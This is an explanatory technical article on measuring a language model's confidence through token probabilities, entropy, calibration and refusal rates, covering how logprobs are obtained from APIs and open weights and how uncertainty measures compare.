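# Token entropy and refusal probability as measures of a language model's confidence, and their use as controls in behavioural experiments

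## What do token probabilities say about a model's confidence?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and at each position in the text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Question answering works the same way. When a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, so should "Darwin".

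A language model assigns a probability to every answer it gives, right or wrong, so researchers use these probabilities to gauge its confidence. A model appears sure of an answer if it gives that answer a probability of 0.97, and unsure if its best answer gets only 0.4. These probabilities are easy to misread, partly because they come in several forms.

### Logits, softmax and log-probabilities

The final layer of the model outputs a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

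$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and assume for simplicity that the model gives no probability to any other token. Logits of 4.575, 0, 0 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

Users of language models mostly encounter these numbers through a setting called the sampling temperature, *T*. The software divides every logit by *T* before it applies the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it and a higher one flattens it. At *T* = 2, the 0.97 in the example drops to 0.77 and the other three options rise to 0.08 each. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change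 the order of the options by probability.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A probability of 1 gives a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.97 gives −0.03, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.61. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, GPT-4o mini had to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as technology, politics, sports or art. It gave "Art" a logprob of −0.028, or 97.2%, and "Sports" a logprob of −4.278, or 1.4%. Not every provider releases logprobs. Where they are available, they can replace the original logits in temperature calculations. Mattei and Loureiro's *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that putting either through the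 softmax gives the same result at every temperature.

### Entropy

The probability of the likeliest option is the simplest measure of confidence, but it ignores how the remainder is spread. Entropy takes in the whole distribution. The measure goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and its formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers on language models use both, so readers comparing entropies across papers need to check the unit. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. With four options, the maximum is 2 bits.

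In the example distribution, the option with probability 0.97 contributes 0.043 bits of entropy and the three options with probability 0.01 contribute 0.066 bits each, so the total entropy is 0.24 bits. Most of it comes from the unlikely options. The table compares this distribution with a flatter one over the same four letters.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Top probability | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
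|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 1.28 |

Here top probability and entropy rank the same distribution as more confident, but they don't always. A model that splits its probability evenly between two options has a top probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. A model that puts 0.5 on one option and spreads the rest evenly over the other three has the same top probability but an entropy of 1.79 bits.

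The assumption that the four letters take up all the probability rarely holds exactly. Suppose half the probability goes to "The", as the start of a full sentence, and the letters share the other half in the same proportions as before. Token entropy, which covers the whole vocabulary, is now 1.12 bits. Answer entropy, which covers only the permitted answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, is still 0.24 bits. The total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, here 0.5, is called the valid mass, and answer entropy can mislead when reported without it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the permitted answers "unexpressed mass" and interprets it as a sign that the list of answers is incomplete.

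Research on human reading uses the same token quantities to measure how predictable a text is for a reader, which is a different purpose.

### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

A probability of 0.97 on the letter A means that the next token will very likely be "A", which is different from option A being 97% likely to be true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that researchers too easily treat the first as the second. It gives the example of a coin biased towards heads. If a model merely continues a sentence about the toss, its probabilities will reflect how often people write "heads", which depends on writers' habits as well as on how coins land. If the model has to predict the toss, it does best by answering "heads" every time, so its probability for "heads" should approach 1 even if the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. Researchers who want the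 60% figure have to ask the model to write it out.

Text also differs from the world because people leave things out when they write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend argue that the probability of a token matches the probability of a not-yet-observed event only if the model's internal estimate of the event is correct and the model produces its answers in proportion to that estimate. Training that rewards correct answers works against the second condition, because a model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on its best guess. They conclude that the overconfidence often reported in instruction-tuned models (models with extra training to follow requests) is less a defect than a category error by the people measuring it.

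Philosophers have discussed the same gap in terms of credence, or degree of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) first equates a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability of the token "Yes" after the question whether he did. Because other tokens also express agreement and take some of the probability, an amended version adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and everything equivalent to it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar proposal and also finds that using a single token gives a credence that is too low. Adding up synonyms corrects for differences in wording, but it doesn't solve the problem in the coin example, which comes from what training rewards.

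Token probabilities may still be higher when a model is right, even though nobody designed them as probabilities of being right, and this can be measured. Mattei and Loureiro, summarising earlier work, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, both for the next token and for answers to questions, and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make this calibration worse.

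### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting the *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, taking the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps with weights for bin size:

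$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is a different property, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for a tie (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

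A confidence measure can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and vice versa. A model that reports 0.7 on every question and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that confidences that never exceed 0.001 can still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

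Temperature scaling separates the two properties. It uses the division by *T* described above, but instead of choosing *T* to vary the output, a researcher fits it on questions with known answers so that the model's confidence is closer to its accuracy.

| Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Top probability at *T* = 1 | Top probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
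| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

At *T* = 1 the model is overconfident in both groups and the ECE is 0.12. At *T* = 2 confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC stays at 0.63 because every question in the top row still ranks above every question in the bottom row. With two options, changing the temperature never changes the ranking, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits and temperature divides every gap by the same number.

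When there are three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for the other. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at *T* = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at *T* = 3. According to the paper, such reversals should be rare, but they mean that the common claim that temperature scaling doesn't change AUROC is strictly true only for two options.

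The correction can be large. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with this one parameter. For a language model, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four-option factual questions and fitted *T* on 1,000 of them. The best value was 4.1, which left an ECE of 0.046, and the AUROC was 0.90. (They repeat the statement about AUROC, though their questions had four options.) A temperature so far above 1 means the raw probabilities were much too extreme. At 4.1, the 0.97 in the earlier example falls to about 0.50. The scale was badly off but the ranking was good, so the raw probabilities may still be useful to anyone who only needs the ranking.

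An AUROC of 0.90 can also arise when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but not right answers from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten sampled answers to each. For one question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of one. For the other, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers, but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong answers to the same question have the same confidence. A test with one answer per question, such as the one Kumaran and colleagues ran, can only compare answers to different questions. That comparison is the useful one for an experimenter whose conditions contain different questions.

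### Refusals and stated confidence

A model may decline to answer because it does not know or is unsure (epistemic abstention), or because the request is judged impermissible (policy refusal). Researchers sometimes read declining as a sign of low confidence, but a policy refusal need not involve any doubt about the answer. Refusal probability, the chance that the response to a prompt is a refusal, covers both kinds, whether researchers estimate it from token probabilities or from repeated samples.

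To study abstention, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions a second time, adding a fifth option not to answer and advising it to be careful. The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, although every question had a correct answer among the options. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them.

The other signal is verbalised confidence, the degree of certainty a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The stated level is generated text, measured separately from the probability of the answer token, so the two can disagree. Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities in principle, because a model that reports 60% for the coin can be both accurate and honest. They grant that current models often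 state poorly calibrated probabilities. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated levels did.

### Why an experimenter controls for confidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model changes its answer more readily on medical questions than on geography questions when a user objects. Each question has two possible answers. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on a typical geography question and 0.55 on a typical medical one. Suppose an objection reduces the logit of the model's original answer by 1 relative to the other answer's, whatever the topic. On the geography question, the probability of the original answer falls from 0.95 to 0.87, and it remains the most likely answer. On the medical question, it falls from 0.55 to 0.31, and the other answer becomes more likely.

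The researcher would see the model keep its answers on geography but change them on medicine, even though the objection was equally strong in both, because the medical questions were harder for it. To find out whether the topic has an effect beyond this difference in difficulty, the researcher has to measure the model's confidence on each question and then either remove the influence of confidence statistically (adjustment) or compare only questions on which the model was about equally confident (matching).

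Refusals can distort the comparison in a similar way. Suppose a model is given 100 prompts in each condition and gives way in half of the cases where it answers. If it refuses 40 prompts in one condition and none in the other, it gives way 30 times in the first and 50 times in the second. Dropping the refused prompts makes the rate one half in both conditions, but only because the example assumes that the model would have given way just as often on the prompts it refused.

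## How are token probabilities obtained from an API or from open weights?

An experimenter's access to a model limits how well they can measure its confidence. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run the model and compute the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Others keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API). An API returns the probabilities of at most a few likely tokens, and for several of the newest commercial models it returns none.

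### Open weights

Suppose a question has four options, A to D. The researcher first puts it into the model's chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. A chat model has learned to answer questions in this format, and if given a bare question, it may continue the text with more questions. Templates differ between models, and some add a system message or turn on step-by-step reasoning by default. Some software also adds the start-of-text marker twice. Printing the formatted text before the run helps to catch these problems.

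The researcher then writes the first words of the reply for the model, for example "Answer:", so that the next token should be a letter. Without this prefix, the model might open with "The correct option is" and give the letter several tokens later. The prefix should not end in a space, because many vocabularies have a token for " A" that includes the space. A separate space before the letter is rare in training text and can distort the probabilities.

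Next, the software runs the model once over the whole text. This forward pass produces logits at each position without the model having to generate any text. The softmax function converts the logits at the last position into the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In recent models, the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens.

Finally, the researcher adds up the tokens that stand for the same answer. In this invented example, the letters appear with and without a leading space:

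| Answer | With a space | Without a space | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.860 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.108 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

The other 0.07 belongs to tokens such as "The", so the valid mass is 0.93, and the answer entropy is 0.50 nats. A researcher who counted only the letters with a space would put A at 0.88 after rescaling, close to the correct value, but would get a valid mass of only 0.68 and might wrongly conclude that the model often ignores the answer format.

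Real outputs contain such variants. In OpenAI's archived guide, GPT-4o mini continues a sentence about the television series *Breaking Bad*, and "because" appears twice among the alternatives, at 96.61% and 0.65%, presumably with and without a space. For a headline about a mayor's transport plan, "Politics" is the most likely token and "Polit" the second, and the model could still complete "Polit" as the same word. Summing variants can also overcount an answer, because the token "A" may begin a sentence such as "A careful reading suggests" rather than name option A. The researcher should therefore check what the model writes after the letter.

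To score an answer of several tokens, the researcher appends each candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model over the result and adds the logprobs of the candidate's tokens. If "Charles" has probability 0.8 and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after "Charles", the full name has probability 0.76 and logprob −0.27. Longer answers tend to have lower totals because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Some researchers therefore use the average logprob per token, which is not the log of the answer's probability. Commercial APIs mostly return logprobs only for text that the model generates, so scoring supplied answers usually requires open weights.

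Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the probability at the answer position depends on which chain the model happened to produce. Suppose seven out of ten chains end with a probability of 0.99 for A and the other three with 0.99 for B. Each chain gives a near-certain answer, but the model's overall probability for A is only about 0.7. A researcher can estimate the overall probability only by generating many chains and averaging the probability of A across them.

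### Raw and processed log-probabilities

Before drawing a token, inference software divides the logits by the temperature and may apply top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Raw log-probabilities come from the distribution before these steps, and processed log-probabilities from the one after. The table applies two common settings to the flatter distribution from the previous section.

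| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Processed, *T* = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| Processed, top-p = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.06 |

The model is the same in every row, so raw values are better for measuring confidence. Processed values show how often each token would appear in sampled text. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can return either and returns raw values by default. Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, calls the raw values "logits" and the processed ones "scores", and has a separate option for each. The names are easy to confuse, and a study that runs two models in different software can end up comparing one model's raw entropy with the other's processed entropy.

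If an API's documentation is unclear about whether the returned probabilities are raw or already adjusted for temperature, a researcher can test this by sending the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. Only adjusted probabilities will change by much more than the small variation between identical requests.

### Why identical prompts give different numbers

Even raw values vary slightly with the hardware and the precision of the arithmetic. To save memory, hosts and researchers often quantise large models, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This rounding shifts every logit a little. If it widens the gap between two answers' logits by 0.2, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.55, but a probability of 0.97 only becomes 0.975. Rounding therefore changes the probabilities most on questions where the model is unsure. Two hosts can serve the same model at different precisions, so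 a paper that reports token probabilities should state which precision it used.

Low precision is also visible in published figures. Within each list of alternatives in OpenAI's guide, the logprobs differ by multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny rounding errors. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has this spacing between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32, so GPT-4o mini's logits were probably in that format. This would also explain why two continuations of "My least favorite TV show" tie exactly, at 49.25% each. With a step of 0.125 and only two options, the next probability above 50% is 53.1%. This resolution is too coarse to measure small differences in confidence between questions.

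Batching is another source of variation. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number it combines depends on how busy it is. The batch size can change the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a different result. For example, in standard double precision, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

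For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answer one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, at which the software always takes the most likely token. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the usual routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

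These differences can also affect accuracy. Jiayi Yuan, Hao Li and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), varied the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, again taking the most likely token each time. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%. Long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to these differences because one changed token can alter the text that follows. Token probabilities read at a single answer position don't depend on such a chain, so their noise should usually be much smaller, though it can still reverse the order of two nearly tied answers.

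Researchers who run their own model can fix the hardware, precision and batch size, but those who use an API can't. xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for the company's Grok models, describes a seed setting for repeatable sampling but does not guarantee repeatable results. It recommends monitoring the "system fingerprint" in each response for changes to the system. Researchers using an API can send a sample of their questions several times and report how much the probabilities vary.

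### What commercial providers return

The table shows the position in October 2026 for five companies. The last of them, DeepInfra, runs open models developed by others.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs | Alternatives per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 in users' tests of older models |
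| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to users | 1 to 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | No, according to users | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | None |
| xAI | Before Grok 4.20 | Yes | 0 to 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | No | None |
| DeepInfra | Open models such as DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 1 to 20 |

Providers limit these outputs partly because detailed probabilities reveal information about the model itself.

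Whether an OpenAI model returns logprobs depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every request for logprobs unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which include the company's strongest model, don't offer "none" and so return no logprobs. The guide implies that the three models that offer "none" do return them at that setting. OpenAI also lists "none" as an option for GPT-5.6, the previous generation.

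This rule creates a problem for experiments on how GPT-6 Luna behaves when it reasons. The only available logprobs come from the model answering without reasoning, and it may then be unsure of a question that it could solve easily with a few steps. Logprobs taken after reasoning also have a drawback. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that they usually show very little entropy.

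Google moved in the opposite direction within about a year. It introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail with an error message that these models did not support logprobs. One user added that logprobs had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well. That seems to have been temporary, because J_Kvt found that they worked on 2.5 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post that mentions the later Gemini 3.6 Flash. A reply to J_Kvt said that the 3 series lacked logprobs by design. The thread doesn't give the replier's role, but the error message supports the claim.

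In its documentation for a layer that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude, Anthropic lists the logprobs field in responses as always empty. Ackerman used five Claude models from 2024 and 2025 and also classed them all as returning no logprobs.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek's current API returns logprobs. Ackerman treated its V3 chat model as one that returned them. For the company's separate reasoning model, Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of older documentation, says that requesting logprobs causes an error. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, researchers can also get logprobs elsewhere. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example, with up to 20 alternatives. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature of the company's own API that forces the model to start its reply with a prefix supplied by the user. On an API without such a feature,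 the researcher has to ask for the letter alone, and the model may not comply.

Requests for logprobs can also fail without warning. xAI's newer models silently ignore them, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes the same treatment for most unsupported fields. With OpenAI, the result can depend on how the request is written. *Create a model response*, the reference for OpenAI's main interface, lists an option to include logprobs with the output text. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from March 2026, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got logprobs only after adding this option. Requests that only specified a number of alternative tokens returned a normal response without logprobs. A script that doesn't check for an empty field could therefore run a whole experiment without recording any probabilities.

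Forum posts also suggest that OpenAI's support changed within the GPT-5 series. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini had to drop logprobs. In the March 2026 tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, the highest number tried, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user asked for as few as two. Another participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A January 2026 post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever the user required output in a fixed data format, although GPT-4.1 did not. Individual users ran these tests, and some of the faults may be gone, so it is worth running a short trial on the exact model and settings shortly before an experiment and saving the full responses.

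### What a truncated list leaves unknown

An API that returns 20 alternatives omits almost the entire vocabulary. When the model is confident, the omitted tokens have little total probability, but they can still account for much of the entropy, as the three unlikely options did in the previous section's first example.

The first step is to calculate how much probability the list leaves out. In Dong's example, the model labels a sentence about a restaurant, and the logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves slightly less than 0.01 for all other tokens. The sum can't exceed one, so it can also be used to check the logprobs. In the sample response in DeepInfra's guide, the logprobs for "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey" correspond to probabilities of 0.998, 0.242 and 0.021, which add up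 to 1.26, so they can't have come from a single distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the API lists the *k* most likely. Call the leftover probability *r* and the smallest listed probability *p*ₖ. The missing part of the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the unlisted tokens. No unlisted token can be more likely than *p*ₖ, or it would be on the list, and none can have more than *r*. So −ln *p* is at least −ln min(*r*, *p*ₖ) for each of them, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit applies when the leftover probability is spread evenly over all *V* − *k* unlisted tokens:

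$$-r\ln\bigl(\min(r,p_k)\bigr)\;\le\;H_{\text{missing}}\;\le\;r\ln\frac{V-k}{r}$$

For example, if a list gives the 20 most probable tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, and the smallest listed probability is 0.001, the unlisted tokens might have a total probability of 0.02. They add at least 0.02 × 6.91, or 0.14 nats, to the entropy, which happens if 20 of them have a probability of 0.001 each. They add at most 0.02 × 16.12, or 0.32 nats, which happens if all 199,980 are equally probable.

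Whether that matters depends on the rest of the distribution. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.961 and the other 19 on the list have 0.001 each, the listed tokens contribute 0.17 nats. The token entropy is then between 0.31 and 0.49 nats, depending on how the remaining 0.02 is divided among the unlisted tokens. Researchers sometimes rescale the listed probabilities to sum to one before computing the entropy. In this example that gives 0.15 nats, half of the lowest possible value. The error varies with *r* from question to question, so it can change which of two questions the model appears more uncertain about.

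Missing tokens affect answer entropy much less. If A, B and C are on the list and D is not, the probability of D as a single token is between zero and 0.001, so D adds at most about 0.007 nats before rescaling. The possible error is larger if the list is short or the answers have several spellings, because each missing variant can have a probability of up to *p*ₖ. Older Grok models list at most eight tokens, so four letters with and without a space would already fill the list.

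A missing token's probability should be recorded as unknown but below *p*ₖ. Setting it to zero makes the logprob minus infinity, and some software substitutes an arbitrary large negative number. Averages that include such a placeholder are meaningless.

### Repeated sampling

If an API returns no logprobs, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The share of samples with answer A estimates that answer's probability. This also works for reasoning models, because each sample includes a new chain of reasoning. Ackerman did this for three older Claude models, sampling at a temperature of 1. For four larger models without logprobs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, he took a single answer at a temperature of zero, which can't be used to estimate how probable the other answers were.

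Token frequencies across repeated draws reflect the distribution after the provider's sampling settings are applied. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings for GPT-6 models that reason, so a researcher can't choose them. According to one participant in the March 2026 forum thread, OpenAI had earlier fixed top-p at 0.98 for such models. If so, the least likely tokens, which together hold about 2% of the probability, might never appear, however many draws a researcher takes.

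The draws also need to be independent, and watermarking could prevent this. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. Anthropic notes that text from some Claude models might lose its watermark when a request changes the temperature or top-p, which implies that the default settings produce one. Some watermarking methods choose each token with a pseudo-random number computed from the words before it. If Claude's works this way, repeated answers to one prompt would agree more often than the model's probabilities imply.

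Sampling is also expensive. The standard error of a share *p* after *n* draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of 0.03, and reducing that error to 0.005 takes 3,600 answers. An experiment with 500 questions needs 500 requests if logprobs are available, and 50,000 if each question is sampled 100 times. Some APIs can return several answers to one request, but this saves little money if the provider charges for all the generated text, as xAI does.

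Entropy computed from a small sample is also too low on average. Rare answers are often missing from the sample, and the calculation then gives them zero probability. The table shows this for two answers with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where the true entropy is 0.325 nats.

| Draws | Chance that all draws agree | Average estimated entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.27 |
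| 20 | 12% | 0.30 |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 0.32 |

With *K* possible answers, the shortfall is roughly (*K* − 1)/2*n* nats when *n* is large, and the standard Miller–Madow correction adds this amount to the estimate. It works well on average in the example, raising the five-draw figure from 0.22 to 0.32. But it can't correct the estimate for an individual question, because five identical answers look the same whether the model is certain or 90% sure. The bias also doesn't cancel when a researcher compares conditions that differ in the number of draws or possible answers. Sampling one condition 10 times and another 100 times would make the first look more confident even if the model's probabilities were the same in both.

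When every draw gives the same answer, the estimated entropy is zero, but the true entropy may not be. If all other answers together have probability *q*, the chance of seeing none of them in *n* draws is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 identical answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on *q* is therefore still about 3%. The first example distribution in the previous section, with 0.97 on A, would produce 100 A's in a row about once in 21 attempts. A single logprob would distinguish it from a distribution with 0.9999 on A, but 100 draws may not.

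## Which uncertainty measure should be used, and does it predict errors?

A researcher can reduce token probabilities or repeated answers to one uncertainty score per question in several ways, and the choice can change which questions appear uncertain. The table lists eight common measures. In the formulas, $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of the *i*th permitted answer, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest of these. $H_t$ is the token entropy at position *t* in a response of *T* tokens, and $y_t$ is the token the model wrote there.

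| Measure | Formula | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer probability | $p_{(1)}$ | Probabilities of the permitted answers |
| Margin | $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$ | Probabilities of the permitted answers |
| Answer entropy | $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ | Probabilities of the permitted answers |
| First-token entropy | $H_1$ | Full distribution at the first position |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | Full distribution at every position |
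| Length-normalised log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p(y_t)$ | Logprob of each token in the response |
| Entropy over sampled answers | $-\sum_a f_a\ln f_a$, where $f_a$ is the share of samples with answer *a* | Repeated answers |
| Semantic entropy | $-\sum_c P_c\ln P_c$, where $P_c$ is the total probability of responses with meaning *c* | Repeated answers, grouped by meaning |

The five entropies rise as uncertainty rises, and the other three measures fall. Many papers also use perplexity, which is *e* to the power of minus the length-normalised log-probability. It therefore gives the same ranking as that log-probability when both are used to order answers by uncertainty.

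If only two answers are permitted, the top-answer probability, the margin and the answer entropy always rank questions in the same order. With more answers, they can disagree. The two earlier distributions both have a top probability of 0.5, but the first splits the rest onto one other option and the second spreads it over three. The model looks more confident in the first if measured by entropy, which is lower there, but more confident in the second if measured by the margin, which is 0.33 rather than 0.

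In an experiment on whether a model gives way to a user's objection, the margin may be the better choice. Suppose the objection lowers the logit of the original answer by 1. In the first distribution, the other option becomes the most probable, as it would if the logit fell by any amount. In the second, the original answer's probability falls to 0.27 but is still the highest, with the other options at 0.24 each.

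### Uncertainty about wording and about content

Free-text answers raise a different problem, because a model can give the same answer in many ways. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model replies "Paris." with probability 0.4, "It's Paris." with probability 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris." with probability 0.3. The first token determines the rest of the reply. The first-token entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three options, although the model always answers Paris.

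The user then asks for the capital of Australia. The model replies "Sydney." with probability 0.97 and "Canberra." with probability 0.03. The first-token entropy is only 0.13 nats, but the more likely answer is wrong. The table gives four measures for three of these replies, counting the full stop as a token.

| Reply | First-token entropy | Mean token entropy | Length-normalised log-probability | Semantic entropy |
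|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 1.09 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 1.09 | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0 |
| "Sydney." | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

The first two rows come from the same model and the same question, but mean token entropy is more than three times as high for the short reply because the long one contains more tokens that were certain. The long reply also looks more confident by length-normalised log-probability, although the model was less likely to write it. If an experimental condition leads a model to write longer replies, its mean token entropy may therefore fall even if its answers are no more certain.

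Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording. The researcher samples several responses to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the measure in 2023, as Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues recount in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), and it became widely known through a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues on detecting false statements by language models. In their method, two responses belong together if each implies the other. The relation to ordinary entropy is exact when the entropy covers whole responses:

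$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text}\mid\text{meaning})$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about content, and the second is uncertainty about wording. All 1.09 nats for the question about France are in the second term, while all 0.13 nats for the question about Australia are in the first.

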